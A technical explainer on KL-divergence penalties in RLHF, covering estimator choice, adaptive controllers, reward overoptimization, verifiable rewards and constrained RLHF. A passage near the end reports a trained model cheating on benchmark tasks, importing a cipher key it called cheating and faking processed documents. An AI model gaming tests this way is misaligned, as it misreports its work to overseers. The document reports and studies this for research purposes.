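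### Per-token and whole-response KL

The whole-response KL is the expected sum of the token-level divergences, so it grows with length even if the policy differs from the reference model by the same amount at every token. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO and got their best results at 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token. When asked for biographies, the supervised model they started from wrote 121 tokens on average, while a PPO-trained model from the AlpacaFarm project wrote 248. At 0.1 nats per token, the whole-response KL would be about 12 nats for the shorter length and 25 for the longer.

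A whole-response target of 12 nats would therefore allow 0.1 nats per token at the start of such a run and only 0.05 by the end. The controller would raise β because the responses got longer, and the policy could lower the measured KL by writing shorter ones. With a per-token target, the policy can instead lower the average by adding text on which it agrees with the reference model. The original OpenAI code avoided both problems in its style tasks by always generating 24 tokens.

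The controller stops working if the target and the measured KL are in different units. If a developer copies the target of 6 nats into code that reports a per-token average, the measured value will be something like 0.25, and β will fall by 2% at every update until training ends. Recommended KL ranges also depend on response length. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* suggests keeping the divergence between 0 and 10, and its example settings cap responses at 32 tokens. Ten nats averages 0.31 per token over 32 tokens, but 0.01 over 1,000.

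### Negative readings

Chance can make an average of k1 samples negative, but only when the true divergence is close to zero. Under the same Gaussian model, an average over 1,024 responses is negative about 5% of the time when the true KL is 0.005 nats and less than 0.1% of the time when it is 0.02 nats. An average that stays negative usually means the responses did not come from the distribution the code is scoring.

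Hugging Face gives two common causes of negative KL estimates. One is top-k sampling, which picks only among the k most likely tokens. If the policy spreads its probability thinly, each of those tokens can be less likely than under the reference model, but the sampler still chooses among them. The other is a minimum length, which blocks the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. If the policy gives that token a probability of 0.99 and the reference model gives it 0.01, each token forced in its place contributes about log(0.01/0.99), or −4.6 nats, so ten of them contribute about −46 nats.

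At β = 0.15, a KL estimate of −46 adds a bonus of 6.9 to the reward, several times the normal spread of reward-model scores. Producing negative estimates may be easier for the policy to learn than the task. The controller lowers β by 2%, as it would for any very low estimate. This shrinks the bonus slightly but also weakens the penalty on real drift, and the policy can push the estimate down faster than β falls. A plain Lagrange multiplier with no clip could drop to zero in one update, which would remove both the bonus and the constraint.

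The fix is to sample from the policy's full distribution, with no top-k filtering or minimum length, and to score the tokens under the same distribution. The scoring also has to include the sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. When Hugging Face left the temperature out of the scoring in an informal test, the KL rose faster than expected and performance fell.

AlpacaFarm's code instead replaces negative token differences with zero. In the three-token example, this raises 0.261 to 0.635. Under the Gaussian model, if the true divergence were 0.005 nats per token, the clamped average would be about 8.5 times the true value. A controller using it would therefore hold the policy much closer to the reference model than the developer intended. k3 can't go negative, but it doesn't fix the sampling problem. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns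 that if the tokens weren't sampled from the policy being measured, k3 doesn't estimate the KL in either direction.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

A training run can apply the penalty in the reward or in the loss, the function that training minimizes by following its gradient. Classical RLHF subtracts the penalty from the reward and treats the estimate as a fixed number. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that replaces the critic with comparisons among several responses to the same prompt, popularized putting the penalty in the loss, with k3 as the estimator.

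The two placements produce different gradients. Changing the policy changes the average of an estimator k in two ways: it changes the value of k for each response, and it changes how often each response occurs. The full gradient is therefore

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π].

The gradient of the expected KL estimate has one term for how the estimate changes with the policy's parameters and another for how the distribution of samples changes. Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the first term, and putting it in the reward gives only the second. An estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient when one term is missing.

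The two-response example, in which the policy's probability of A rose from 50% to 90%, shows the size of the error. The trainable parameter is the log odds of A. The true gradient of the KL is 0.198, and training moves against the gradient, so the penalty should make A less likely.

| Estimator | Gradient if in the reward | Gradient if in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.198 | 0 |
| k2 | −0.101 | 0.198 |
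| k3 | −0.202 | 0.400 |

k1 is correct in the reward and useless in the loss, where its gradient averages to zero. k2 is correct in the loss despite its biased value. k3 in the reward has the wrong sign. It penalizes the rare response B by 2.39 and the common response A by 0.14, so training makes B rarer still. k1 gives B a bonus of 1.61, which pulls the policy back. The negative values that make k1 a noisy measurement are necessary for its gradient.

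These errors could make an adaptive controller fail. With k1 in the loss, raising β adds noise without restraining the policy, so the controller would keep raising it. With k3 in the reward, a higher β can increase the drift, which raises the measured KL and causes the controller to raise β again. Using k3 in the loss is less serious because it pulls the policy back, and the controller can correct the strength of that pull.

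### What the 2025 and 2026 studies found

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, proved the results for the loss in general. They showed that using k3 in the loss follows the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), and that the effect comes entirely from the w − 1 term, included only to reduce noise. The reversed penalty leads to a different optimum. In the two-response example at β = 0.1, the standard penalty puts 99.995% of the probability on A, and the reversed penalty puts 95.2% on it.

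Using k3 instead of the correct gradient matters more when the divergence is large. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β at 0.001, and the two gave similar trade-offs between reward and KL. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with a large divergence between them at the start. The correct token-level gradient reduced the KL, while k3 made little progress. A gradient that also counted each token's effect on later tokens worked better still. A per-token penalty in the loss misses that effect, but a penalty in the reward can capture it because PPO credits each token with the rewards that follow.

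In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with β from 0.05 to 1. Using k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. Using k1 in the loss was unstable in several runs and otherwise resembled training with no penalty. Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss were stable, but k1 in the reward performed better. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on college science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, it was 15.94% and 3.65%.

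The collapse is strong evidence against using k3 in the reward. The smaller gains are harder to interpret, because the same β restrains the policy by different amounts under different estimators. Performance also fell as β rose, and in another experiment, on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, performance was best with no penalty.

Libraries still offer the risky combination of k3 and a KL penalty in the reward. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documents such a penalty with k1 as the default and k3 as an option. It describes k3 with Schulman's phrase "strictly better", but Schulman was comparing the estimators as measurements of the KL divergence.

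Researchers have since looked for one formula that gives both the right value and the right gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) confirms that k2 has the right gradient in the loss but the wrong value. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes "k3+", which has k3's value and k2's gradient. It also shows that k2's gradient becomes biased when the samples come from an older version of the policy, though usually less than the gradients of k1 and k3. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that only k2 allowed stable training on whole sequences for diffusion language models, which refine many tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right.

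### Estimators under low-rank fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices. These matrices had about 0.2% as many parameters as the model. They included each penalty in the reward, with β set to 0.02, and ran each version three times. AI judges compared the trained models' answers to 805 instructions with answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

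| Penalty | Win rate after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| k1 | 46.7% |
| k2 | 47.1% |
| k1 with negative values set to zero | 47.5% |
| None | 48.2% |
| k3 | 49.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 49.8% |

The Jensen–Shannon penalty compares the policy and the reference model with the average of the two. k1 had the lowest win rate, but it also limited the true KL most effectively. By step 180, the true KL was six times higher with no penalty than with k1. The ranking may therefore reflect how far each policy had moved as much as the quality of the estimator. Holding the KL equal across runs, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their controller, would have separated these effects.

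k3 in the reward did not collapse here, although the KL grew faster with it than with k1. The small β and the frozen weights may explain the difference from Shah and colleagues' results.

### When the optimizer causes the drift

Lambert notes that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. The Adam problem in Hugging Face's reproduction is a good example, because the measured KL was high and the model really had drifted. Adam divides each parameter's step by a number that includes a stabilizing constant. PyTorch's version effectively shrinks this constant early in training, by a factor of about 32 on the first step at the usual settings, so parameters with tiny gradients get much larger updates.

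The approximate KL was 0.00237 with PyTorch's Adam, about six times the 0.00037 with TensorFlow's. The largest increase in any token's probability was 81% with PyTorch's Adam and 23% with TensorFlow's, and PPO's clipping took effect 4.4 times as often with PyTorch's. Implementing TensorFlow's update rule in PyTorch brought the approximate KL back to 0.00037. The ordinary GPT-2 performed about the same with either optimizer, but GPT-2 XL had much larger spikes with PyTorch's Adam, especially on the positive-tone task.

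The 0.00237 is a k2 estimate, per token, of how far the policy moved from its version before the update, while the GPT-2 XL peak of 17.5 nats is the divergence from the reference model over a whole response. Hugging Face's current software logs the first quantity as "approxkl" and the second as "objective/kl", and only "objective/kl" belongs in the controller. The first is still worth watching, since in this case it revealed the oversized steps within two passes of training.

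## Fixed, adaptive or no KL penalty

A controller can hold the KL divergence exactly at its target without improving the model's quality. Whether it helps depends on how true quality changes as the policy drifts from the reference model, and on whether a penalty improves quality at the same KL divergence.

### True quality against KL divergence

Tracking true quality through a training run takes a great many human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead treated the scores of a "gold" reward model as the truth. This was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter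 policy against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model without using those scores in the training.

The main runs had no KL penalty. As the policy drifted, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d standing for √KL, the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where R is the gain over the initial policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the runs. (The constant b has nothing to do with the KL coefficient β.) The formula breaks down very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

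Noise alone in the reward model would not produce a peak. If the proxy score equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, however high the score goes, so more optimization never hurts. Gao and colleagues inferred from the decline that their proxies had worse problems than this kind of noise. Those problems are the reason to limit optimization.

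### What the curve implies for a target

Setting the derivative of R to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so true quality peaks at

KL* = e^(2(a/b − 1)).

If k is the actual divergence divided by KL*, the policy achieves a fraction √k · (1 − ½ log k) of the best possible gain. The constants a and b cancel, so the same table applies to every reward model that fits the curve.

| Divergence as a multiple of the best one | Share of the best gain |
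|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |

Precision matters very little near the peak, where a controller that stays within 10% of a perfectly chosen target loses about 0.1% of the gain. Choosing the wrong target loses far more. A target four times too low loses 15% of the gain and one four times too high loses 39%, so it is safer to err on the low side.

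The formula may not give the exact shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. It fitted well, but a quadratic in d had a similar error. Under the quadratic, half the best divergence gives 91% of the maximum gain and twice the best gives 83%, so the peak is a little sharper but the advice is the same.

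The location of the peak is harder to know. Gao and colleagues could keep the coefficient a constant across reward models of different sizes, while b changed smoothly with size, and larger reward models gave better gold scores. The peak's location depends exponentially on a/b, so small changes in b move it a long way. If a is three times b, the peak is at 55 nats, and a 10% decrease in b moves it to 106 nats.

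The size of the policy mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL. A developer can therefore reuse a KL target for a larger policy with some confidence, but not for a new reward model. The size of the preference dataset doesn't help in choosing a target either. More comparisons gave better gold scores, but Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

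KL targets don't carry over between training methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or only 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 responses. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n for both the improvement and the later decline. Gao and colleagues also note that a well-aimed change can alter a policy's behavior substantially while adding little KL, so a low KL doesn't prove that the behavior has barely changed.

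### A penalty or an early stop?

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The weight did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. A stronger penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much like stopping an unpenalized run early.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence. A developer who saw only that score would conclude that the penalized policy was better, even though the gap between its proxy score and its true quality was wider. PPO's clipping, which slows drift indirectly, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and the researchers could not explain why. They also warned that the whole result might be sensitive to the training settings, so it is not established as a general rule.

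In human ratings from the original project, Ouyang and colleagues found that KL coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and that the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. These results are still consistent with the idea that quality depends on the final divergence and not on how a run reaches it, because the comparison let the divergence differ between runs. A run with no penalty can drift past the divergence at which ratings peak, and a run with a coefficient of 2 may hardly move from its starting model.

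If that is right, a controller that holds the policy at 10 nats should give about the same true quality as a fixed β that happens to end at 10 nats, or an unpenalized run stopped there. The controller's advantages are practical, in that it reaches a chosen divergence without a search for β, makes runs comparable, and lets training continue without passing the limit.

An adaptive controller may not save many runs, though. If a developer knows only that the right β lies between 0.01 and 0.32, six runs that start at 0.01 and double β each time will include a value within a factor of √2 of the right one. Under the Gaussian approximation from the controller section, KL is proportional to 1/β², so the divergence is within a factor of 2 of the right one and the loss is at most about 8%. The same range of β corresponds to a 1,024-fold range of KL, and covering that equally well also takes six runs,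 each with four times the KL target of the one before. The controller shortens the search only if the developer knows more about the right divergence than about the right β. That is likely after a change in reward scale or policy size, but unlikely with an unfamiliar reward model.

No published experiment appears to compare fixed and adaptive β for language models at equal compute. The closest is still the 2017 robotics test, in which the adaptive penalty barely beat the best fixed one, but that penalty measured drift from the previous policy. Later work has used both kinds of β to measure how much reward a policy gets at each level of KL divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method of training directly on comparisons, ran PPO at target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats and its own method at four fixed values of β. The new method got more reward at a given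 KL, but the algorithms differed too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the controller. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the coefficient to measure the same trade-off for PPO and a rival algorithm, and found very similar trade-offs for both.

A useful test would give each method the same total number of training runs, including those used to choose β or the KL target, and then have people or a reward model not used in training judge the final models. Based on Gao and colleagues' result, the methods should perform equally well at equal KL.

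### From controllers to small constants

Developers have used both adaptive and fixed KL penalties from the start. Ziegler and colleagues adapted β for the style tasks but fixed it for summaries. In 2022, Ramamurthy and colleagues adapted β with a gain of 0.2, which let it change by up to 4% per update, while Ouyang and colleagues tuned a fixed β.

Fixed KL coefficients became more common than adaptive ones, and Lambert points to this change in the code. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, included an adaptive controller up to version 0.11.4, but a later rewrite removed it. Open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, applies a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss.

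Lambert doesn't give a reason for the change, but the evidence above suggests one. If true quality barely changes over a twofold range of KL, a roughly tuned constant provides most of the benefit. It also avoids the controller's early weakening of the penalty, but it needs retuning whenever the reward scale changes.

### Rewards that a program can check

Researchers dropped the KL penalty as they adopted reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. Lambert argues that such rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. That is plausible, because fluent or flattering prose can raise a reward model's score but doesn't affect whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution.

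*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, describes such a recipe. Its reasoning stage covers mathematics, science, code and problems that need tools, with a pass-or-fail reward. The developers started from an existing variant of GRPO and removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement". The objective for training agents has no KL term either. (The reasoning objective does contain a β, set to 2, but it is a bound on something else.) The report does not compare runs with and without the KL term, so it gives no measure of the benefit.

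According to Lambert, the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models, up to and including Kimi K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi's announcement. Omitting the reference model saves substantial computation at that scale, because a KL penalty requires a second model to score every token.

Ivison, Yin and colleagues, including Lambert, looked at the trade-off more directly in *TMAX* (2026), where they trained models to carry out command-line tasks. Their runs often collapsed after about 300 training steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but gave a lower reward overall than no penalty, though they published no figures for either effect. They chose β = 0, and their recipe raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of command-line tasks, from 42% to 57%.

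The penalty was probably poorly suited to that problem. Ivison and colleagues attribute the collapse largely to small numerical differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. The two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the errors matter more in long interactions. Instability grew after 10 turns and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than 5. A penalty for moving away from the reference model slows all learning, including useful learning, and only incidentally limits this mismatch.

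Their main remedy instead drops individual tokens from the update when the two probabilities are too far apart. Ivison and colleagues set the limit at a difference of 0.1. *GLM-5* has a similar rule, but it requires the ratio of the probabilities to lie between 0.5 and 2. A token whose probability goes from 0.001 to 0.003 passes the first rule and fails the second, and the reverse is true of one that goes from 0.50 to 0.65.

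These rules measure the distance from the policy that generated the data, as the 2017 PPO penalty did. They keep training stable but, like that penalty, do not limit total drift.

*GLM-5* also shows that a model trained without a KL penalty during reinforcement learning still needs a way to preserve its earlier skills. Training on one goal after another eroded those skills, so the developers added a final stage in which earlier checkpoints act as teachers. For each token, the advantage is the teacher's log probability minus the policy's. Averaged over the policy's own responses, this advantage equals the negative of the policy's KL divergence from the teacher, so the final stage is devoted entirely to reducing that divergence.

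### Staying close without a penalty

When rewards are checkable, the policy often stays fairly close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. Lambert shows a run of a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0 in which the reward climbed over about a million responses, while the KL rose at first and then fluctuated.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning on example answers or GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, the GRPO models stayed closer to the original model and kept more of their other abilities.

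The mathematics is simple for a pass-or-fail reward. Suppose the reference model solves a problem with probability p. Among all policies that always solve it, the closest is the one that keeps only the correct responses and divides their probabilities by p so that they add up to one. Every response it gives is then 1/p times as likely as before, so its divergence is

KL = log(1/p).

Perfect performance requires a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats if the reference model succeeds half the time, 2.3 nats if it succeeds 10% of the time, and 4.6 nats if it succeeds 1% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training converges to the perfect solution closest to the reference model, or to the closest one the policy can represent.

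Intuitively, RL trains the policy on its own responses, so it mostly reweights what the policy already does. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the policy toward answers from another source, which may be far from its own even if they are equally correct. In a further experiment with four training methods, those that learned from the policy's own samples caused less forgetting, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the lower forgetting to the policy's own data rather than to other features of the algorithm, such as KL regularization. It found that supervised training also caused much less forgetting when it used new samples from the policy at every epoch.

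Pass-or-fail rewards limit drift for a second reason. GRPO scores each response against the average for its group, so when every response in the group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the reward stops changing the policy. A reward model nearly always scores some responses above others, so its reward keeps changing the policy long after the responses are good enough.

The evidence has some gaps. The theorem requires the set of possible policies to be convex, which is not true of neural networks. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, a quadratic function of KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task, but 71% in language models. Their best predictor was KL(π₀ ‖ π), the reverse of the divergence that RLHF penalizes, though the RLHF direction explained 93% of the variation in the toy task.

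They did not test frontier-scale models or reinforcement learning on samples from older versions of the policy. The second gap matters in practice because Ivison and colleagues' recipe and the agent training in *GLM-5* both generate responses while the policy is being updated, so some of the samples always come from a slightly older version.

### Where a limit is still needed

Learning from its own samples doesn't protect a policy from a flawed reward. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy this way without a KL penalty, and it ended up writing the same gibberish for every prompt. Gao and colleagues' unpenalized policies also learned from their own samples, yet their KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and their gold scores eventually fell. Staying as close as possible to the reference model doesn't help much if the responses with the highest reward are bad.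 The standard advice to limit drift therefore still applies to learned rewards.

Checkable rewards can also have loopholes. Ivison and colleagues later used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to review their 14,601 training tasks. It flagged 76% as having tests too weak to confirm that a model had finished the task, and another 11% as giving away the answer. The team then repaired most of them.

After training, the 9-billion-parameter model also cheated on at least two benchmark tasks. In one, it was supposed to break a cipher but imported the key, after calling this cheating in its own reasoning. In the other, it deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholders with the same names and filled in the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero, but they might have earned credit on a weaker test. Fixing the test is a better defence than a KL penalty, which is crude here because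 reading a key from a file takes only a few tokens and may need very little divergence.

Many models also need training on qualities that no program can check. *GLM-5* has a general stage for skills such as empathy, writing and role-play, which combines fixed rules with two kinds of learned judge. The report acknowledges that one of these, the ordinary reward model, is easier to exploit, and uses the combination to compensate. The report describes removing the KL term for the reasoning stage, so it is weak evidence that learned rewards are safe without one.

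For such rewards, KL may not be the best quantity to limit. When Gao and colleagues plotted true quality against the proxy score instead of KL, PPO and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike. Training also directly optimizes the proxy score, which makes it a natural quantity to constrain.

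## Constrained RLHF against reward overoptimization

A developer can limit the reward-model score instead of the KL divergence. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed doing so in two stages. They first find the proxy point, the score at which a reward model stops tracking true quality. They then train the policy until its average score reaches that point, and use Lagrange multipliers to keep the score from rising further.

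Constrained RLHF is designed for composite rewards. Several simple reward models each measure one aspect of a response, and training maximizes a weighted sum of their scores. Developers usually tune the weights over many runs, and the best weights depend on how long training lasts, because a longer run pushes some scores past their proxy points, beyond which higher scores no longer mean better responses. Stopping early doesn't solve this, since each score may pass its proxy point at a different time.

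### The test setting

The policy, GPT-2, had to write the next line of an everyday conversation from the DailyDialog dataset, given five earlier lines. One of its two rewards was METEOR, which measures how closely the line matches the one in the original conversation, counting shared words, synonyms and phrasing. The other, the intent reward, is 1 if a classifier puts the generated line in the same category as the original, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

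The researchers used an average of six other text metrics as a proxy for true quality. Three measure word overlap with the original line (SacreBLEU, BLEU and ROUGE-2), and three measure variety and length (unique three-word sequences, vocabulary size and longest response). The researchers scaled each metric to a range of 0 to 1, averaged each group of three, and then averaged the two results.

They picked these metrics so that quality would rise and then fall as either reward increased, not to imitate human judgment. The experiments can therefore show whether the method handles overoptimization, but not how common it is.

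### Finding the proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues trained policies on one reward at a time, with no KL penalty and five random seeds per reward. They measured quality 20 times during each run. Quality rose and then fell for both rewards, which gave each its own proxy point.

These separate points are not the best pair of thresholds, because the two rewards are correlated. Training on one reward finds the best point along its own path, and that path depends on how the other score moves. Suppose true quality is x + y − x² − y², where x and y are the two scores. Its maximum is 0.5, reached when x = y = 0.5. If training on x alone also raises y half as fast, so that y = x/2, quality is 1.5x − 1.25x², which peaks at x = 0.6. If it lowers y half as fast, quality peaks at x = 0.2.

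The researchers therefore pooled the measurements from all ten runs and fitted a surface that predicted quality from the intent and METEOR scores. They ignored regions with little data and took the surface's highest point, whether or not any run had passed through it. This point was 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

The fit was rough because it used only about 200 measurements to estimate the 66 coefficients of a degree-10 polynomial in two variables. The peak stayed in the same general region when the fit used only five measurements per run, so its approximate location seems reliable, but the second decimal place may not be.

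### Four objectives

There are several ways to turn proxy points into a training objective. The table compares standard PPO with the four new versions.

| Method | What training aims for | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Highest weighted sum of rewards | KL below a target |
| PPO-SAT | Each reward close to its proxy point | None, only a penalty for missing |
| μ-PPO | Lowest KL | Each reward at or above its proxy point |
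| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum of rewards | Each reward at or below its proxy point, KL below a target |
| ξ-PPO | Lowest KL | Each reward equal to its proxy point |

PPO-SAT penalizes the squared distance between each reward and its proxy point. It still needs a weight for each reward, so the original tuning problem remains. It also handles binary rewards badly, because the published pseudocode applies the penalty to individual rewards instead of their average. With an intent target of 0.48, the penalty is 0.52² = 0.27 for a match and 0.48² = 0.23 for a mismatch, so the policy minimizes the penalty by never matching instead of matching 48% of the time.

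μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reverse the arrangement of the adaptive KL controller: they fix the reward and minimize the divergence. Moskovitz and colleagues took the idea from Gao and colleagues, who compared KL to a resource that the policy spends. The reward constraints are essential, since a policy that only minimized KL would never leave the reference model.

The Lagrangian for μ-PPO is

−KL(π ‖ π₀) + Σ μᵢ · ( E[rᵢ] − θᵢ ),

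where θᵢ is the proxy point for reward i and μᵢ is its multiplier. For given multipliers, the best policy is again a tilted reference model, with Σ μᵢrᵢ in place of r/β. With a single reward, β is therefore 1/μ. In the two-response example from the background section, requiring an expected reward of 0.881 leads to μ = 2, which gives exactly the same policy as a KL penalty with β = 0.5.

With one reward model, then, a well-chosen KL penalty can reach any ideal policy that this method can. The method only differs in how it decides where to stop. With several reward models, the multipliers also set the balance between the rewards.

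### Why an equality constraint needs negative multipliers

Under μ-PPO, a multiplier falls to zero once its reward is high enough. Training then stops pushing that reward up but doesn't hold it down, so the reward can keep rising past its proxy point if it is correlated with another reward that is still too low.

Under the Gaussian approximation from the controller section, stopping this can require a negative multiplier. Suppose two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 across the reference model's responses and a correlation of 0.8. The multipliers then raise the average rewards by μ₁ + 0.8μ₂ and 0.8μ₁ + μ₂. If the target gains are 2 and 1, setting μ₁ = 2 and μ₂ = 0 meets the first target exactly but raises the second reward by 1.6. Meeting both exactly requires μ₁ = 3.33 and μ₂ = −1.67, so training has to penalize the second reward while optimizing the first.

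ξ-PPO's extra precision requires more KL, 2.5 nats instead of 2. The additional KL is justified only if exceeding a proxy point lowers quality.

### The algorithm

Each round of training has five steps:

1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. Separate critics, one for each reward and one for the KL term, estimate the advantage of every token.
3. The current multipliers combine these advantages into one.
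4. PPO updates the policy using the combined advantage, and each critic learns from its own reward.
5. Each multiplier moves up or down depending on how far its reward is from the threshold.

Separate critics are useful because the multipliers keep changing. A single critic for the weighted sum would become outdated whenever a weight moved, even if the policy stayed the same. The drawback is having to train an extra critic for every reward.

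At the published settings, the pseudocode goes through 20 minibatches five times per round and updates the multipliers after each minibatch. That makes 100 multiplier updates per round, all based on the same set of responses.

Noise and constantly shifting objectives made the multipliers unstable, so the researchers squashed them into a fixed range. For inequality constraints they used a sigmoid, which gives values between 0 and 1. For equality constraints they used tanh, which gives values between −1 and 1. With N constraints and squashed multipliers sᵢ, the combined advantage is

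A = (N − Σ sᵢ) · A_KL + Σ sᵢ · Aᵢ.

A multiplier therefore adds weight to its own reward and subtracts the same weight from the goal of staying close to the reference model. With one constraint, the weights are as follows.

| Squashed multiplier | Weight on low KL | Weight on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The bounds on the tanh multipliers rule out some mixtures of the rewards and the KL term. If one of two multipliers is negative, the KL term has a weight above 1, so the other reward always has less weight than the KL term. The Gaussian example needs that reward to have 3.33 times the KL term's weight, so with tanh multipliers it would miss at least one of its targets. ξ-PPO still roughly met its targets in the DailyDialog experiments.

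Squashing also makes multipliers slow to leave the ends of their range. The squashing function is nearly flat there, and its slope scales each update twice, once in the gradient and once when the updated value passes back through the function. For the same violation, a tanh multiplier at 0.9 moves about 28 times more slowly than one at zero.

Momentum in the optimizer makes this worse. It adds a fraction of the previous update to each new one, which normally smooths out noise but can also keep a multiplier rising after its constraint is satisfied. Moskovitz and colleagues found that multipliers became "sticky" in this way, and they reduced the momentum to 0.1. At that setting, each update reflects almost only the latest gradient, rather than roughly the last ten as at the more usual 0.9.

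The researchers also changed how they measured violations, subtracting the threshold from the rewards that responses actually earned instead of from the critic's estimates. Critics are inaccurate early in training. A critic that overestimates the METEOR score, for instance, would lower the METEOR multiplier while the policy was still short of the target. Using the actual rewards avoided wrong weights and slow learning at the start.

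### Results

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the highest quality scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end of training. The comparison was fair in its use of training runs. Finding the proxy points had taken ten runs, so the researchers also gave PPO and PPO-SAT ten runs each to choose their weights.

μ-PPO met or exceeded both constraint thresholds, and ξ-PPO stayed close to them. As expected from the correlation argument, μ-PPO kept raising the intent score past its proxy point, which the researchers suggest explains its slightly lower final quality.

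All-PPO kept both rewards below their limits but did worse than the other two constrained methods. Its multipliers and rewards swung widely during training. The researchers attribute this to its objective, which trains the policy to maximize the same rewards that the constraints hold down. ξ-PPO's METEOR multiplier also oscillated, though with long stable periods in between.

They then trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, without changing the settings they had tuned for the original length. ξ-PPO was more stable overall, but in one of its three runs, both the METEOR score and quality dropped after about twice the original length, with METEOR falling below the threshold. The method therefore reduces the need to match the weights to the length of training, but long runs still need monitoring.

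Raising both thresholds by 10%, to about 0.53 for intent and 0.25 for METEOR, lowered quality because training ignored the KL term and pushed the rewards beyond their useful range. Lowering both by 10% made quality rise faster at first, since the policy met the easier targets sooner and could start reducing its KL, but quality then leveled off at a lower value. The joint proxy points gave better results than the separate ones.

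Judging by the curve Gao and colleagues fitted, an error in a KL target matters much less. That error isn't directly comparable to one expressed as a percentage of a raw score, though. The plots of the one-reward runs cover intent scores of only about 0.44 to 0.50, so a shift of 0.048 is large relative to that range.

### Finding the thresholds in a single run

Ten preliminary runs would take a lot of compute for a large model, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find the thresholds during training. They used the Nelder–Mead method, which searches for a maximum without gradients. With two rewards, it keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds. ξ-PPO trains the policy to reach each pair, and the researchers measure the policy's quality there. The search then replaces the worst pair with a new one, usually on the opposite side of the other two, and repeats.

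A few practical rules made this work:

- The first candidates were small random changes to the untrained policy's own scores. Random pairs from the whole range often asked for impossible combinations, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score.
- Each pair could use at most an eighth of the training steps, so that the policy didn't spend most of the run chasing an unreachable target.
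- If a new pair was within 5% of one that the policy had already reached, the search reused the earlier measurement.

The search performed well in one run of 256,000 steps. That is less than a fifth of the total for ten preliminary runs and a final run, each 128,000 steps long, which add up to about 1.4 million steps.

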